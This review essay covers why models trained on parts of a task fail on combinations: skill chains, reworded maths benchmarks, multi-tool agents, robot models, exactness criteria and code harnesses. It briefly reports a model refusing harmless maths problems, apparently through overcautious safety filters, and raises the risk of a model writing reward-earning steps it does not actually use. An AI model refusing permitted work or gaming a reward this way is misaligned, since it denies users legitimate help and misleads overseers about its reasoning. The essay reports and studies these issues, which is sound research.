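Training a model on the parts of a task often doesn't prepare it for the whole, so testing only the parts is unreliable. Suppose an assistant has 20 skills, such as looking up a date, converting a currency and sending an email. One test per skill will show whether each works alone, but users ask for several things in a row. If skills can repeat, there are 20² = 400 ordered pairs and 20⁵ = 3.2 million ordered chains of five. Passing the 20 tests doesn't guarantee good results on these combinations, since Yu He and colleagues' error bound allows a model that rarely fails on single skills to fail on most sequences.

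### Which chains to test

A developer can't run 3.2 million tests but can run a random sample. If 300 randomly chosen chains all succeed, the developer can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of all chains fail. The sample can still miss a rare fault. Suppose the assistant works perfectly except that it always fails when it has to convert a currency right after looking up a date. That pair occurs in 40 of the 8,000 chains of three, so a sample of 300 would miss it about 22% of the time.

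A developer can find such faults with fewer tests by checking pairs of neighbouring skills. Each chain of three skills contains two such pairs, so 200 well-chosen chains can cover all 400. This works for faults that depend only on neighbouring skills. A model may also fail because the fifth step needs a result from the first, so the developer should also test a random sample of longer chains.

It also helps to know whether a step failed by itself or because an earlier one went wrong. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026) scores each tool call twice, once after a correct history of earlier calls and once after the history the model itself produced. A call is correct if the model picks the right tool and gives it the right inputs. The difference between the two scores measures how far early mistakes spread, separately from the decline that comes from a longer history.

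Chains of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty. *Composition Collapse* (2026) tested models only on chains of facts they had shown they knew. Among chains of the same length, the failure rate varied by up to 66 percentage points depending on the structure of the task. Shin and colleagues' model also did much worse on sequences made entirely of commands it had never practised in combination. Developers should therefore report accuracy by the length of the chain and by how rarely its pairs occur in the training data, because a single average can hide a combination that almost always fails.

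### Reworded, scrambled and chained problems

Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) took 100 school maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. They reported that the 25 language models they tested consistently did worse on the new versions, and concluded that language models may not really reason. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of these models and found a statistically significant change in only 8. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, which explained the effect in about half of the 8. With only 100 original problems, however, the retest could have missed a small decline. It also left out the versions in which Mirzadeh and colleagues had added irrelevant clauses.

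In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) made much harsher changes to problems from AIME, an American school maths competition. They wrote words backwards, arranged the text in a zigzag, or mixed in a second problem that the model had to ignore. The mathematics stayed the same, and the prompt explained how to decode the text where necessary. Decoding a problem and then solving it is a composed task. GPT-5.4 lost 3% of its accuracy on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%, so this gap has nearly closed for these models. Five open models did worse, with average losses of up to 54%, and some scored zero when the researchers interleaved two problems letter by letter. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, but mainly because it refused to answer.

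Golikov and colleagues also put several unrelated, unaltered problems into one prompt and scored only the last. All the open models, including one with 120 billion parameters, became less accurate as more problems preceded the last one. The closed models lost less accuracy. This is a failure on familiar parts, because the models could often solve the last problem when it was given alone.

Models that reason before answering are better at combining steps that depend on one another, but they still sometimes fail. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) measured how often a model fails a two-step question even though it can answer both steps. The rate was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, a reasoning model of the same generation. For DeepSeek's models, it was 41% without reasoning and 31% with it. Larger Llama 3 models did better only up to a point, with no improvement between 70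 billion and 405 billion parameters.

*AgentCoMa* (2025) tested models on questions that combine a commonsense step with an arithmetic one. Models averaged 51% on the combined questions, 29 points below their score on the separate steps, and the gap was just as large for reasoning models. In about three quarters of the failures, the model had solved both steps separately. People without special training solved the combined questions about as often as they solved both steps separately.

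*Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied harder mathematics. GPT-5.4 broke 354 problems into steps, and six open models with 8 to 671 billion parameters made eight attempts at each step and each whole problem. On 33 to 48% of the problems, depending on the model, the model solved every tested step at least once but never the whole problem, even when the prompt listed the steps and their answers. Removing problems with probable grading errors lowered the range to 24 to 37%.

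These shares don't apply to mathematics in general, because the researchers chose problems on which one small model had shown this pattern. They also didn't test the final step, which combines the earlier results, because its answer is essentially the answer to the whole problem. Some of the failures may therefore occur because the final step is hard in itself. Listing the steps did help an 8-billion-parameter model. Of 38 AIME problems it had failed, it solved 45% when given the right steps and 13% when given steps from a different problem.

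Some leading models still perform poorly on longer problems. In *Reasoning Models Lose their Way with Long Deduction*, Alnegheimish, Ilieva and Kim tested eight reasoning models on logic puzzles that require up to 22 dependent deductions. The accuracy of all eight fell to chance as the number of deductions grew.

### Agents with several tools

*DynamicMCPBench* (2026) tested 24 models as agents using tools on live servers. On average they completed 39% of tasks that needed one or two tools, 23% with three or four, and 13% with five or more. Success in one attempt also overstated their reliability, since even the strongest models scored 7 to 8 points lower when they had to succeed in all three attempts.

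The pattern fits Yu He and colleagues' pilot, in which practice on single calls did not prepare a model for several. But part of the decline may come from ordinary mistakes, which add up in longer tasks. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026), which tests agents with unreliable tools, reports similar declines. One model, for example, fell from 58% to 46% as tasks needed more tools. The paper attributes these declines to compounding risk, because one badly handled error can spoil later steps.

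Stronger models do much better on some of these tests. In *PlanBench-XL* (2026), where an agent must find its way through a very large set of tools, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 77% of tasks, most other models solved fewer than 60%, and two 8-billion-parameter models solved none. But reasoning at length does not reliably protect models from irrelevant information. *AgentNoiseBench* (2026) adds noise to the information that agents receive, and in most settings the models that reason before acting were less robust than the others. They often failed to filter out the noise, and sometimes invented explanations that made it seem reasonable.

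Agents often complete much of a long computer task without finishing it. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) gave each agent up to three hours per task. GPT-5.6 Sol finished 32 of 77 tasks, and several weaker systems earned substantial partial credit on tasks they failed. The newer GPT-6 Astra worked more efficiently. In the first 40 steps of long runs, 28% of its commands repeated an earlier one, compared with 50% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

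### Robots and new pairings

The largest gaps are in robotics. A vision-language-action model receives camera images and a written instruction, and outputs the robot's movements. *Correcting WHERE, Preserving HOW* (2026) tested these models on tasks from their training and on rearranged versions of those tasks. The table shows the share of tasks that three recent models completed.

| Model | Trained tasks | New target region | New target object | New scene |
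|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 94.0% | 40.5% | 25.0% | 41.0% |
| X-VLA | 97.6% | 39.0% | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 94.6% | 14.5% | 9.5% | 0.0% |

*Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (2026) tested new pairings more strictly with a small model, SmolVLA. The robot had to pick up a named object, and each object appeared in three of five regions during training. Success was 44% for the pairings seen in training and 0% for objects in the other two regions. The robot still often grasped an object, but the instruction no longer determined which one.

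Robots with two arms must also coordinate them. In *Arm-wise Compositional Generalization in Dual-Arm Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), π0.5 completed 37.0% of familiar tasks and 2.9% of new combinations. A modified architecture reached 21.5% on the new combinations, but did worse than π0.5 on the familiar tasks. Partial progress again predicted success poorly. A version of π0.5 with a separate model for each arm reached 41% of the intermediate goals, close to the modified architecture's 44%, but finished only 5.5% of the tasks. On some tasks, it could grasp the objects, but one arm didn't wait for the other and the arms collided.

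In *APT* (2026), two robot models carried out reworded instructions about familiar objects almost as well as the original ones when they received one instruction at a time. They had difficulty when a single prompt asked for two tasks in a row, and a model with a different pretraining method handled those prompts better.

*Same Scene, Different Task* (Yang, Na and colleagues, 2026) traces some of the failures to a shortcut. A robot that has only seen the yellow cube go onto the yellow plate can learn to act on the picture and ignore the instruction. The researchers therefore keep the picture but change the instruction to a new combination, such as putting the yellow cube on the green plate. No recording shows the correct movement for this, so their method finds another recording in which the robot performs the required skill. Training then adjusts the network's internal code for the changed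 instruction until it produces the right movement in the other recording. This improved success on new combinations for three models in simulation, and for one of them on a real robot, while success on trained combinations stayed high.

This training signal is close to an explicit reasoning objective because it scores whether an internal code identifies the skill needed at each moment. It also changes the data, since the model now receives instructions for combinations that no demonstration covers.

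### Exactness as a criterion

*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) proposes a general criterion: a system generalises out of distribution on a given input only if the computation it uses at inference has the same structure as the process that generated the data. A network fitted to examples of x² fails this criterion because it only approximates the curve where it had data, whereas the formula itself squares any number. How the system found its rule doesn't matter, so training may use a neural network to search for a formula, as long as the system then relies on the formula.

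An answer is subject to the limits of every fitted component used to produce it, including a network that reads Sudoku clues for an exact solver. Logic Tensor Networks fail the criterion because they use fitted networks to estimate how true each statement is. Shahid and Rothe's iterative version fails for the same reason.

The same rule explains why small errors can matter in long chains. If step k adds an error of at most ε_k, and step j can multiply an error in its input by at most L_j, the final error after n steps is at most

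Σ_k ε_k · L_{k+1} · … · L_n.

For 20 steps that each add an error of 0.0001 and can double any incoming error, this limit is about 105. If the steps pass errors on unchanged, it is 0.002. Exact steps add no error, so chaining them is safe.

Rocha and colleagues support the criterion with small experiments. A network trained on x² between −3 and 3 gave about 1,100 for x = 200, where the correct answer is 40,000. As a control, they used the absolute value of x, which consists of two straight lines. A common type of network can represent this function exactly and extrapolates it with almost no error.

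In another experiment, the target was sin(x² + y²), and the test points lay further from the origin than the training points. A search over formulas recovered the exact rule. Because the sine repeats, the rule and the training data together determined the answers for 56.3% of the test points, and the formula got these right. Six networks trained on the same data had an error of 4.43 on these points, although the correct values all lie between −1 and 1. The networks mostly agreed with one another, so comparing them did not reveal the errors. But when the researchers removed the sine from the search's building blocks, the search returned a wrong formula.

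These experiments test values outside the training range, which by Wiedemer and colleagues' standard is extrapolation rather than a new combination of familiar parts. A system must be exact to be right on every possible input, almost by definition, but exactness is too strict a test for predicting which systems will be useful on new combinations. Redhardt and colleagues' networks only approximate their tasks, yet they predicted new combinations almost perfectly. The error limit also applies less directly to a model that writes out its steps. Once it has written "10", the next step starts from exactly 10, so an internal error carries over only if it was large enough to change the written number.

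For language models, Rocha and colleagues rely partly on Mirzadeh and colleagues' conclusion, which the later retest weakened. The rule about paths is still useful because a developer can apply it before running any test, by checking which parts of a system learned their behaviour from data and which answers depend on those parts.

### Putting the combination in a program

A developer can have a program combine the steps, calling the model for each part. The Recursive Language Model, a harness by Zhang and colleagues, works this way. The model writes code that divides a task among fresh copies of itself, and long documents are kept outside its prompt. A loop in code runs as reliably over 1,000 pieces as over ten, so the remaining risks are that the model writes the wrong program or that a copy does its part incorrectly.

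The harness does not help every model. On eight demanding benchmarks, without further training, a 30-billion-parameter model averaged 22.6 alone and 15.3 in the harness, while a newer 27-billion-parameter model averaged 30.5 alone and 46.1 in the harness. The benefit of training also depended on what the training tasks had in common with the test. Training with outcome reward on short tasks helped with longer versions of the same tasks, but the eight benchmarks needed different ways of splitting the work, and there it raised the newer model's average by only 2.4 points.

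The researchers had to supply more of the solution to get better results. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 separate examples from each benchmark and had it design a suitable program and invent practice tasks that the program would solve. Supervised fine-tuning on about 9,500 of the resulting traces raised the average from 46.1 to 58.5. The designer therefore still provides the harness, knowledge of the kind of task to expect, and practice problems that require the right decomposition.

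Zhang and colleagues also found that the fine-tuned model often failed to combine whole tasks that it could solve separately. They chose 87 tasks that the model solved 97.5% of the time, then joined random sets of four, so that solving each task unlocked the next. If its errors were independent, the model should have completed about 90% of the sets (0.975⁴), but it completed 55.2%. Some of the difference may come from choosing tasks on which the model happened to do well, but the model also had two attempts at each task. Advising it to pass the remaining tasks to a fresh copy of itself lowered the score to 47.2%, while fine-tuning it on examples of doing so raised the score to 77.5%.

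*Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) compared ways of solving the reworded school maths problems, and a method that has the model write a program was the least robust. If the model misreads the problem, the computer runs the wrong solution "with certainty", whereas a model reasoning in words may still recover.

### Training for robustness, and its own shortcuts

An objective that scores reasoning can make a system more robust, as the robot experiment of Yang and colleagues suggests. It can also create a new weakness, because a network may satisfy it through a shortcut, like the driving network that labels pedestrians as red lights. A language model could similarly learn to write steps that earn a reward without using them to reach its answer. Because high scores on the steps don't rule this out, the developer also needs test combinations on which the shortcut and the intended reasoning lead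 to different answers.

Rewarding intermediate steps doesn't always help, even on ordinary tests. Wang, Ma and colleagues trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter model, one rewarded only for final answers and the other also rewarded for solving intermediate steps. On their 354 problems, the first solved 29.9% without help and the second 27.1%, compared with 21.5% before training. The two runs also differed in fine-tuning, practice order and number of attempts, so the small difference in results is weak evidence about the rewards.

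Behaviour that developers train on separate requests, including safe behaviour, may not carry over to combined requests, and nobody can test every combination. Caution can also spread too far. Golikov and colleagues suspect that safety filters made Claude Opus 4.6 refuse harmless maths problems written in an unusual form. Marra and colleagues distinguish between encouraging compliance and enforcing it. Rewards and penalties only encourage it, because they let a model trade compliance against other goals and guarantee nothing about future inputs. A separate program can enforce compliance by blocking any proposed action that breaks a formal rule, but this protection depends on correct information about the situation and a rule that captures what people intended. The robot and agent studies measured competence, so they are only indirect evidence about safety. According to Marra and colleagues,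 researchers have yet to establish when guarantees about single components extend to the whole system.
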